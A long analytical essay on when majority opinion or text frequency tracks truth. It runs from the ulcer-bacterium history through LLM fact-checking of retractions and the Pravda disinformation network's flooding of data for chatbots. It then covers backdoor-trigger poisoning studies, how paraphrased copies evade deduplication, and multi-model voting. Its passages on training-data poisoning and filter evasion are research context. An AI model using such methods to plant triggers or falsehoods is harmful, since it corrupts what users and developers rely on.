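A minority view about the cause of stomach ulcers turned out to be right. In 1984 Marshall and Warren reported in *The Lancet* that they had examined the stomachs of 100 patients and found a curved bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in almost all of those with ulcers. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacterium, developed gastritis (inflammation of the stomach), and published the result in 1985.

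A count of texts in 1985 would have overwhelmingly favoured acid and stress as the cause of ulcers, but the evidence did not yet justify confidently blaming the bacterium either. It was present in ulcer patients, but it might have settled in stomachs that were already damaged. Marshall had given himself gastritis, not an ulcer. A careful reader at the time could reasonably have said that the cause was in doubt.

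The count would have hidden that doubt because most of the older texts had no bearing on the new claim. Someone writing a textbook in 1960 had never heard of the bacterium and would have blamed acid whether or not the bacterium caused ulcers. Goldman's formula for the value of an additional opinion uses the ratio between how likely that opinion is if the claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false. Here the ratio is 1, so a thousand such textbooks add no evidence against the claim.

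Better evidence came from treating the infection. In a trial that Marshall, Warren and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of the patients who remained infected, compared with 21% of those whose infection had cleared. In a similar trial that Hentschel and colleagues in Vienna reported in 1993, ulcers returned in 86% of the patients who received a placebo with their acid-reducing drug and 8% of those who received antibiotics with it. In 1994 an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

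In 2005, when Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize, a count of that year's medical papers would have clearly favoured the bacterium, but a count of everything ever written might not have. If every writer had switched in 1994 and output had grown by 5% a year, the new answer would have made up about 42% of the total by 2005 and reached half in 2008.

Searching for the word "acid" would also have been misleading, because the correct explanation still includes acid as a contributor to ulcers. Common painkillers such as aspirin cause many of the ulcers that the bacterium does not.

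### Models that have read only old books

Training a model only on text from before a certain date should let researchers test how it handles ideas that won acceptance later. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931, and propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries. They also cite Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

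Keeping later text out of the training data has proved difficult. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, note that talkie correctly identifies the US president in 1936. Library stamps, catalogue entries and editors' notes add modern text to old books, and training a model to follow instructions can introduce more. For their own model, Luo and colleagues removed as much modern text as they could and restricted the answers used in instruction training to words from the historical sources, plus a short list of common function words.

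Early results on scientific discovery are mostly negative. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes a model trained on text from before 1900. Its developer told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once generated the claim that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea that later became the foundation of quantum theory. Usually it failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the observations.

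*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports that a very small model sometimes produced statements about a moving Earth, but did so less often after further training on texts that placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. The paper does not treat these statements as evidence that the model could reason its way to a Sun-centred system.

These tests are harder than the ulcer case because they require an idea that appeared in few or no training texts. The right answer about ulcers was already in print in 1985, so a model trained on text up to that year would only have had to find it and judge how well the evidence supported it.

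### Papers that journals have withdrawn

When a journal retracts a paper, the original claim is wrong or unreliable, but the paper, its press coverage and the articles that cite it remain in circulation, and the retraction notice may be only one more document. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three open models on 161 papers retracted before October 2023. These were among the retracted papers that had received the most public attention, so the models were more likely than usual to have learned of the retractions.

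Given the title and abstract, the models described 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted. They often gave as a reason that the abstract did not mention a retraction, so they may have relied on the prompt rather than on what they had learned. When they recognised a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of the likely consequence, in which OLMo-3-7B confidently repeats an invalidated claim without properly accounting for the later correction.

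Making models report retractions more readily may not help, because retractions are rare and even a low rate of false reports matters. Thelwall also tested models on 34,070 papers from eight journals, almost none of which had been retracted. In about 49,000 usable answers based on the full text, the models wrongly reported a retraction 55 times, or 0.11%. If one paper in a thousand has been retracted, and a model identifies 15% of those while wrongly flagging 0.11% of the rest, only about 12% of the papers it flags will actually have been retracted.

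### Why the majority is usually the better bet

The same arithmetic applies to minority claims in general. Suppose a small minority of experts disputes the standard answer on 100 questions and is right on five of them. A model that follows the majority gets 95 questions right, and one that follows the minority gets five. A general preference for dissenting views would have produced the right answer about ulcers earlier, but also many more errors on other questions. Most questions also have several competing minority answers, of which usually at most one is correct.

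Vladika and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how often medical reviewers reverse themselves. Of the 512 verdicts that changed, 275 started as "supported" or "refuted". Of these, 160 became "not enough information", so the other 115 must have switched from one firm verdict to the other. That is 7.5% of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane reviewed more than once. The rate would be somewhat higher among questions that started with a firm verdict, and probably lower among those that Cochrane saw no need to review again. In either case, assuming the opposite of a firm verdict would usually have been a mistake.

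A rule can improve on always following the majority if it picks out the right exceptions. Suppose it sides with the minority only when a claim has a certain feature, such as support from a controlled trial. Let h be the fraction of correct minority claims that have the feature, f the fraction of wrong ones that have it, and m the fraction of all minority claims that are correct. Assuming that the majority is right whenever the minority is wrong, the rule gains more answers than it loses only if

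h/f > (1 − m)/m.

If five in a hundred minority claims are correct, a feature must be more than 19 times as common among the correct ones as among the wrong ones to make a claim that has it more likely correct than not. Being ignored or ridiculed by experts falls far short of that ratio, because people with wrong theories are ignored and ridiculed too.

Deferring to the majority can also prevent errors from being corrected. If every researcher had accepted the standard account of ulcers, nobody would have run the antibiotic trials. But deciding what to investigate is different from deciding what to tell a patient. A 5% chance of being right can justify a cheap experiment without justifying a change in treatment. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) similarly argues that classifying an object from outside the solar system as possible alien technology should lead to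 further investigation without favouring one explanation.

### What distinguishes the exceptions

That paper also discusses Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century doctor who noticed that far more women died after childbirth in one hospital ward than in another. The difference persisted, and he traced it to doctors who went from dissecting corpses to delivering babies without properly washing their hands. He had no germ theory to explain it, and many of his colleagues rejected his conclusion.

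A strong association did not set Semmelweis's claim apart, because the competing theory had strong associations too. The miasma theory held that bad air caused disease, and outbreaks really did cluster around swamps, sewers and foul smells. *Position* (2026) uses this example to argue that a strong correlation and a coherent explanation can sustain a wrong theory for a long time, even as evidence against it builds up. Semmelweis's case was stronger because he intervened by making doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths fell. The antibiotic trials provided the same kind of evidence for ulcers, since removing a harmless bacterium should have made little difference to whether ulcers came back.

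Independent repetition also matters. One of the retracted papers in Thelwall's test claimed superconductivity, the conduction of electricity without resistance, at close to everyday temperature and pressure. Like Marshall and Warren's work, it presented surprising measurements in a leading journal. But according to the journal's retraction notice, the paper did not accurately describe the materials, the measurements or how the data had been processed. By contrast, a separate group in Vienna gave ulcer patients antibiotics and got much the same result as Marshall's team. A published measurement alone would probably fall well short of the 19-to-1 ratio, while a large effect that independent teams reproduce in controlled trials might exceed it.

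The majority's response to contrary evidence is harder to interpret. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that physicists thought carried light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists kept believing in the ether and supposed that something hid its effects. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it became shorter by just enough to explain the result. In hindsight this looks like a way to rescue a failing theory. But when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers saved Newton's theory by supposing an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Adding an assumption to protect a theory doesn't show that the theory is wrong, unless the assumption fails a test of its own.

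If experts who have examined new evidence keep moving towards a minority view, that movement is also more informative than the view's share of all texts. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used language models to track explanations of high-temperature superconductivity in the research literature. One explanation dominated at first, but discoveries of new materials and new methods shifted support among its rivals, and the question is now openly disputed. Counting papers by date can show such shifts, but in this study paper counts did not capture how ideas spread through citations. Researchers can also move towards a fashionable mistake. The surprisingly popular method takes another approach and identifies answers that more people give than their peers expect.

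To use any of these clues, a model has to recognise good evidence. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open models to grade the evidence behind medical claims on a four-level scale, and their grades were no better than chance. A simple program that read the models' internal numbers did better, but it relied largely on wording and did not carry over to new topics or other grading systems. The claims included 395 medical reversals, which are standard practices that a randomised trial later overturned. Even a model that graded the earlier evidence perfectly could have endorsed the wrong treatment in these cases, because the practices had appeared well supported before the trials.

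The task may also have been close to impossible. More than 95% of the graded claims were one-sentence findings from single trials, and a program had graded them by the trials' risk of bias. A sentence reporting that a drug reduced relapses doesn't show whether the researchers assigned patients at random or how many dropped out, so a person would struggle to grade it too. In 1988, someone deciding whether to take the bacterium seriously would have needed to know how Marshall and Warren ran their trial, and most texts that mention a finding leave out those details.

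## Can repetition be manufactured?

A reader who can't check how researchers reached a finding may judge it by how many texts repeat it. This is safe only while repeating a claim takes a lot of time or money. Running a controlled trial takes years, but anyone can publish another page stating a conclusion in seconds, and language models can now write such pages for almost nothing.

The number of false texts needed to make a false answer the majority depends on how much other people have written about the question. If n honest texts answer it, someone who wants a false answer to make up a share s of the total has to add ns/(1 − s) texts. A 90% share takes 36 false texts when there are four honest ones, and 900,000 when there are 100,000.

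### Copies that nobody planned

Most repetition on the web has no such purpose. Newspapers print the same agency report, mirror sites keep full copies of encyclopedias, and automated pages scrape text to attract advertising. Katherine Lee, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues measured this duplication in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022). Nearly 14% of the articles in one news collection had a near-copy elsewhere in it, compared with 3% of the pages in C4, a widely used web corpus. One 61-word sentence occurred in C4 more than 60,000 times.

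Accidental copying adds little evidence, for the reasons Goldman gave, but it repeats true and false statements alike. Someone who deliberately floods the data with a claim can choose one that honest writers have not addressed.

### The Pravda network

In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in several languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network, known as Pravda, published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently to influence language models more than human readers. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

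NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) gives an average of about 18,000 articles for each false claim. That is close to 3.6 million articles divided by the 207 false claims that NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, had found on the network. If the average was calculated this way, it counts every article as promoting one of those claims, and the true number is probably lower.

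NewsGuard's first audit brought the network wide attention. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard put 15 false claims to each chatbot in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone with malicious aims. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no real response.

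A second group of researchers got a much lower figure in April 2025. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, they used the public websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok to ask each chatbot 13 questions, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

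Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's audit and led to 14 of those citations. Another five, which closely followed details in Pravda stories, led to the other 20. The remaining three concerned false claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited the network. The researchers therefore blame data voids, subjects that reliable sources have covered so little that a search turns up whatever else there is.

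Data voids explain the citations better than they explain the false answers. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, but Copilot produced almost all of the Pravda citations. Most of the false answers must have had another cause, such as other websites, something the model learned in training, or a tendency to accept the question's assumptions.

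The researchers also treat data voids and grooming as competing explanations, and expected successful grooming to produce citations on all kinds of questions. But flooding takes the least effort where few honest pages exist, so a competent propagandist would produce the same pattern expected from data voids. Propagandists can also create a void by inventing an event, since at first nobody else has written about it. The researchers acknowledge that some voids may be artificial.

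### Why the figures differ

Later tests have produced different figures. NewsGuard ran a second audit in late 2025. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit, commissioned *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), for which researchers chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. In the largest test, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro used software to generate questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, then collected nearly 90,000 answers.

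| Test | Questions | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 10 chatbots | 34% repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13, most of them on obscure claims | 4 chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard, late 2025 | 30 on Russian false claims | 10 chatbots | 20% repeated the claim |
| NPR | 15 Russian, Chinese or Iranian false claims, each put in two ways | 6 chatbots | About 25% failed to debunk the claim clearly |
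| GDI | Subjects chosen as data voids | 2 models | About 70% repeated contested or false claims |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 from propaganda and news | 5 models | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives |

The choice of questions probably accounts for most of the range. GDI looked for subjects where models are weakest, and its count includes claims that are contested but may not be false. Greene and Shapiro sampled broadly, and their rate was below 10% even on questions drawn from propaganda, and lower still on ordinary questions about Ukraine. Neither figure is an error rate for chatbots in general, because nobody knows how often real users ask each kind of question.

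Thephrasing of the prompts also affects the results. A third of NewsGuard's first 450 prompts were malign. If chatbots had repeated the claim in response to 70% of those and only 15% of the others, the average would still have been 33%.

The tests also scored partly correct answers differently. When NPR asked about a made-up report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to a French magazine and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR classed answers that mixed right and wrong elements as muddled and counted them as failures, while the *Misinformation Review* study counted only answers that confirmed the false claim. Its researchers accuse NewsGuard of failing to distinguish answers that repeat a false claim from answers that flag it. Since NewsGuard did count debunks separately, the disagreement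 presumably concerns answers like Meta AI's.

Harder questions alone can't explain the gap between the first two tests. The five questions from NewsGuard's audit produced 160 of the 416 answers in the second test. Even if all 21 false answers had been among those 160, the rate for those questions would have been 13%, well below NewsGuard's 34%. The remaining difference must come from phrasing, scoring, the choice of chatbots or changes to them in the weeks between the tests.

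Most of the systems could search the web, although Claude, one of the ten in the first audit, gained that ability only later the same month. Search can help or hurt. NPR tested chatbots on false stories that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Many were probably too recent to be in the models' training data, so the chatbots needed search to find the corrections. But Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. NPR also found that the chatbots did better than ordinary search results, where sometimes every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood.

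NPR and the *Misinformation Review* researchers asked their questions in English, so their results may understate the problem for people who use other languages. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) examined 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave about Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Answers that cited these sources did not necessarily repeat falsehoods. The rate did not rise before the election, so the researchers mainly blame how the assistants find sources.

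### Repetition inside the training corpus

These tests show little about the effect of flooding on training, because a chatbot with web search may have found a claim only moments before repeating it. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examines training data directly, comparing an open corpus with texts that the Chinese state scripts or curates for the country's media. Such texts are a long-standing form of manufactured repetition intended for a human audience.

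About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in the corpus matched. That is 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. Material that makes up a small share of a corpus can therefore make up a large share of the training data on one subject.

The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, further on state-coordinated texts. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. This shows that such text can shift a model, but it probably overstates the effect of the same number of documents scattered through a whole corpus, because the model was trained on them together at the end.

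Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Nine people compared answers without knowing which language each had come from, and they rated the Chinese version as more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. State media may not be the only cause, since censorship also affects what ordinary people write in Chinese.

Honest publishers can add to the imbalance by restricting access to their work. FDD, a Washington think tank, points out in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) that leading newspapers in democracies often charge for access or block the programs that collect text for AI, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar is free. Training data may therefore contain a false claim more often than its correction, even if newspapers published the correction more often.

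### A share or a fixed number?

A tiny amount of corrupted training text seems to be enough to affect a model's output. Alber and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature Medicine* that replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation made models more likely to produce harmful medical statements. The damage did not show up on the usual medical benchmarks.

That percentage is a share of all the training text, most of which has nothing to do with medicine. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens. If the accurate text about a particular treatment came to three million tokens, the false text would make up a quarter of the training text about it. The result is compatible with models following each answer's share of the text on a question, and it doesn't show that a few false texts can outweigh a large body of accurate ones on the same question.

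In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of planted documents needed to corrupt a model hardly changed with the model's size. Because the largest corpus was about 43 times the size of the smallest, the share of the training data that had to be planted fell by roughly the same factor.

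But those documents taught the models a hidden trigger, a cue that sets off unwanted behaviour, rather than changing a belief about the world. Honest text almost never contains such a cue, so nearly all the text that follows it comes from the planted documents, even if billions of ordinary pages are added. The cue only has to appear often enough for the model to learn it, so the outcome depends on the absolute number of planted documents.

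A larger corpus usually contains more accurate pages about what causes arthritis as well as more false ones, so Souly and colleagues' result gives no reason to think that a fixed number of pages could overturn a well-documented fact. An invented scandal about a minor official is more like the trigger, because nobody else has written about it. A small, fixed number of pages might be enough in that case, whatever the size of the corpus, though the trigger experiments did not test this.

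### Removing duplicates

Developers commonly remove duplicate documents before training. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, software can break each page into overlapping sequences of, say, five words, and compare two pages by

similarity = sequences in both pages / sequences in either page.

A 300-word article contains 296 overlapping five-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 291 of the 301 sequences found in either, a similarity of 97%. Deduplication software would delete one of the versions under any ordinary cut-off. Comparing every pair among a billion pages would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, so in practice the software reduces each page to a short fingerprint and compares only pages whose fingerprints partly match.

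Removing duplicates works well against plain copying. Suppose a page with the false answer X appears seven times word for word, while three independent pages give the true answer Y. Keeping only one copy of each page turns a seven-to-three majority for X into a three-to-one majority for Y. Lee and colleagues also found that models trained without duplicates reproduced memorised text about a tenth as often and predicted new text at least as accurately.

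If someone rewrites the X page seven ways, however, the versions share few five-word sequences and the filter keeps all seven. It also keeps translations, which matters for a network that publishes in several languages. Training may not correct the error either, because all the rewritten pages repeat it, and Krestnikov's models did not favor correct solutions over a consistent error.

Removing duplicates can also favor a false claim. Suppose seven people independently make the same mistake, X, on seven pages, while three newspaper pages carry one agency report that correctly says Y. Removing the duplicates increases the majority for X from seven-to-three to seven-to-one. If an editor checked the report before printing it, that copy added some evidence for Y, but the software deletes it along with the copies nobody checked.

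A model may learn even undisputed facts less well when verbatim copies are removed from its training data, because models recall facts more reliably the more often they are mentioned. The loss is probably smaller than the drop in mentions suggests, since a model is likely to learn less from a verbatim copy than from a new sentence.

Blocking a known source excludes all its articles, including paraphrases. The developers of TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, exclude websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. But articles also spread to other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia pages that cited the network, and few developers would exclude Wikipedia.

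NewsGuard tested two filters together on a commercial model. One blocked unreliable publishers, and the other supplied a correction whenever a question matched a false claim in its database. The model repeated none of the false claims in 30 prompts, compared with 20% for ordinary chatbots. NewsGuard sells the data that both filters use. The test used the kind of claim its staff had already catalogued, so the result doesn't show how well the filters would handle a false story on the day it appears.

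## Does polling several models, or one model many times, find the truth?

Someone using a finished model can't filter its training data, but can ask it the same question many times, or ask several models, and take the most common answer. As with human sources, this works only if the answers don't share the same mistakes.

### Asking one model many times

Researchers call repeated polling of one model self-consistency. The software samples the model's reasoning and answer at a temperature above zero, perhaps 40 times, and counts only the final answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that 40 samples raised the score of PaLM-540B, an early Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school arithmetic problems.

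With enough samples, the answer that wins the vote is the model's most probable final answer. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that accuracy then approaches the share of questions on which that answer is right. As with human voters, a right answer with 30% of the probability can still win if the rest is spread across many wrong answers. But if one wrong answer has the other 70%, a single sample is right 30% of the time and a vote of eleven samples only 8% of the time.

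Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting hurts. Two small models answered each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, 64 times. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66% for Llama-3-8B. These percentages include questions the model almost always got wrong anyway. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because the average gain was larger than the average loss. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) likewise finds that voting helps on easy questions and makes no difference or does harm on hard ones.

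The size of the majority didn't reliably show which answers to trust. When Qwen's samples agreed most, their most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. The model's confidence didn't help either. In samples with a different answer from the most common one, the model typically assigned its chosen answer at least 700 million times the probability of the next option, after it had already written the reasoning that led to that answer.

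*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports a far larger loss. On a task of checking mathematical solutions, voting cut GPT-OSS 20B's score from 76.3% to 32.0%, which the paper attributes to a wrong rule that the model applied consistently. If the score is plain accuracy, voting can't explain the whole drop. The right answer can lose a vote only if it appears in no more than half of the samples, so if a model is right in 76.3% of single attempts, voting should give the right answer on at least 53% of questions. Something else probably differed between the two runs.

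### Asking different models

Models from different developers learn from much the same text, so if most of the text on a question gives a wrong answer, a vote among the models may only count the same error several times. A vote could still help where the models make different mistakes.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with over 12,000 questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If they had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of the models. Across those questions, its actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%.

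On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. For six of these, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. Near-unanimity against the official answer was therefore a good sign that the models were right.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one public leaderboard and 42% on another. Random choices would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Faulty questions may explain part of this pattern, since they make up a larger share of a model's apparent mistakes as it improves. Test writers also make some wrong options more tempting than others, so even two people with no common sources would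 match more often than chance.

Shared knowledge doesn't explain all of the agreement between models. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) showed models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. The strings gave no basis for choosing, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than expected by chance, with correlations of up to 0.35.

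### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The researchers conclude that voting doesn't help and that no vote can recover some of the answers that individual models got right.

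These figures support the weaker conclusion that voting would help a user who didn't know which model was best. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above the models' average. The 98.4% is also no evidence of knowledge, because fifteen programs guessing independently, each with a one-in-four chance of being right, would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

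The researchers don't give a chance level for the 87%, and that level may be high. If the figure is the share of mistaken models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%, and two models picking wrong options at random would average 67%.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

A standard formula converts N voters into an equivalent number of independent ones. If the correlation between any two voters' errors is ρ, the number is

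N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, ten voters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of voters is worth more than two.

In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), the stock movement predictions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.96 with one another, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas the majority of three independent models of the same quality would have been right 64.9% of the time. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models from seven families was equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 independent voters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

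### When agreement between models helps

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) got better results from a panel. Qwen3-235B, an open model, wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Each member of a panel that included models from three other developers then solved the problem once, independently and without seeing the 12 solutions. The method chose the solution whose answer matched the panel's most common answer. The table compares this method with a vote among the 12 solutions, in percentages. The last column comes from a separate analysis of the panel's own answers.

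| Test | Form of answer | Vote among 12 solutions | Choice by the panel | Best possible choice | Whole panel gives the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths | Number | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad maths | Mostly numbers and formulas | 65.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 | 4.0 |
| MATH-500, competition maths | Number or formula | 95.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 | 0.4 |
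| GPQA, graduate science | One of four options | 33.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 | 3.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | One of up to ten options | 43.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 | 14.3 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 20-point gain is six problems. The panel also outperformed Qwen scoring its own solutions. On four tests, the panel matched or beat four programs trained to grade solutions, though some margins were within the noise.

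To check whether the panel won only because it included better models, Liu compared groups of the same size and average accuracy. Distinct models still beat repeated samples of one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024. But Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member of a very unequal panel. This is consistent with the Colombian test, where scores ranged from 58% to 91%.

Liu's GPQA scores look too low. On the same 198 questions, Bahuguna's much smaller Qwen model scored 37% with voting, while the larger model in Liu's test scored 33%. Something in Liu's set-up, perhaps a limit on answer length, may have lowered the larger model's score, which makes the science results less reliable than the mathematics results.

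### Sharing a question and sharing a mistake

Liu measured an error correlation of 0.68 between samples from one model and 0.47 between models from different families. By the formula above, even a panel of unlimited size with a correlation of 0.47 is equivalent to only about two independent voters. Such a panel could still do well, because this correlation measures whether models miss the same questions, not whether they give the same wrong answer.

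Liu's own formula separates the two. Let s be the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer. The chance that all M models agree on that answer is

sᴹ × (the chance that all M models are wrong).

Suppose four models are each right 60% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.47. In Liu's statistical model, all four are wrong on about 18% of questions, compared with 2.6% if their errors were independent. If a wrong model has a 20% chance of giving the tempting wrong answer, all four give it on only 0.03% of questions, but if that chance is 90%, they all give it on about 12%.

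There is therefore no single level of correlation at which polling stops working. At 0.96, as with the stock predictions, it adds almost nothing, while at around 0.5 the result depends on how much the wrong answers vary. In competition mathematics, different mistakes usually lead to different numbers. When all four of Liu's models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 77% on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro. Some of the shared GPQA errors came from following a common convention, such as reporting a quantity in the unit textbooks normally use.

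The subject alone doesn't determine whether errors cluster, since the panel was unanimously wrong slightly more often on olympiad mathematics than on GPQA. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found clustered errors in mathematics. On MATH problems where a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of its wrong answers. On AIME problems, the range was 20% to 63%.

For their main test, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took 25 samples from each of five open models on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. They tried five ways of combining the answers, including weighting by stated confidence, and none consistently beat a single sample. Yes-or-no questions are the hardest kind for a majority vote because all the wrong votes go to the same answer, although the researchers call them the most favourable setting for polling.

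### Answers that are more popular than people expect

A majority can be wrong even when some voters know the answer. In *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, McCoy and Prelec (2017) point out that superficial information may be widespread while only a few experts have the information that corrects it.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to find the experts' answer among a crowd's responses. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method chooses the answer that more people gave than the group predicted, called the surprisingly popular answer.

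Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people know it as a large, historic city in the state and answer yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. According to RetailWire, McCoy said only a third of the MIT students asked got it right.

The paper's mathematical model has the same split, with 67% voting yes and 33% voting no. People who vote yes expect 86% of the group to say yes. People who vote no suspect others will make the mistake and expect 71% to say yes. The average prediction is 81% yes and 19% no. Since 33% actually vote no, "no" is more popular than predicted, and the method correctly chooses it.

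In the model for a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, 67% again vote yes, with the same confidence on each side. But the average prediction is only 42% yes, so the method correctly chooses "yes". The votes and confidence levels are identical for the two questions, so no rule that uses only those can get both right.

Across 490 questions put to people, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge.

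The method needs a minority who know the answer and also know that most others will get it wrong. If people have no idea what others think and predict an even split, the method follows the majority. It can also go wrong if people underestimate how common a false belief is. If 10% of a group say the Earth is flat and the group expects only 5% to say so, "flat" is the surprisingly popular answer.

### Why the method does worse with language models

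An early variant for single models looked promising. *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) reported gains of up to 24 points on TruthfulQA with GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. But TruthfulQA consists largely of questions with popular wrong answers, so it favours any method that discounts popularity.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked models to predict how the group would vote, as Prelec and colleagues had asked people, and found that using these predictions to choose an answer brought no consistent benefit. The models predicted one another's answers better than they identified the truth, and a group of models rarely contained an informed minority. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test for experts, the opposite of the method's choice was right 80% of the time. The exam's developers had screened out questions that leading models could answer,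 so that figure is a poor guide to ordinary questions.

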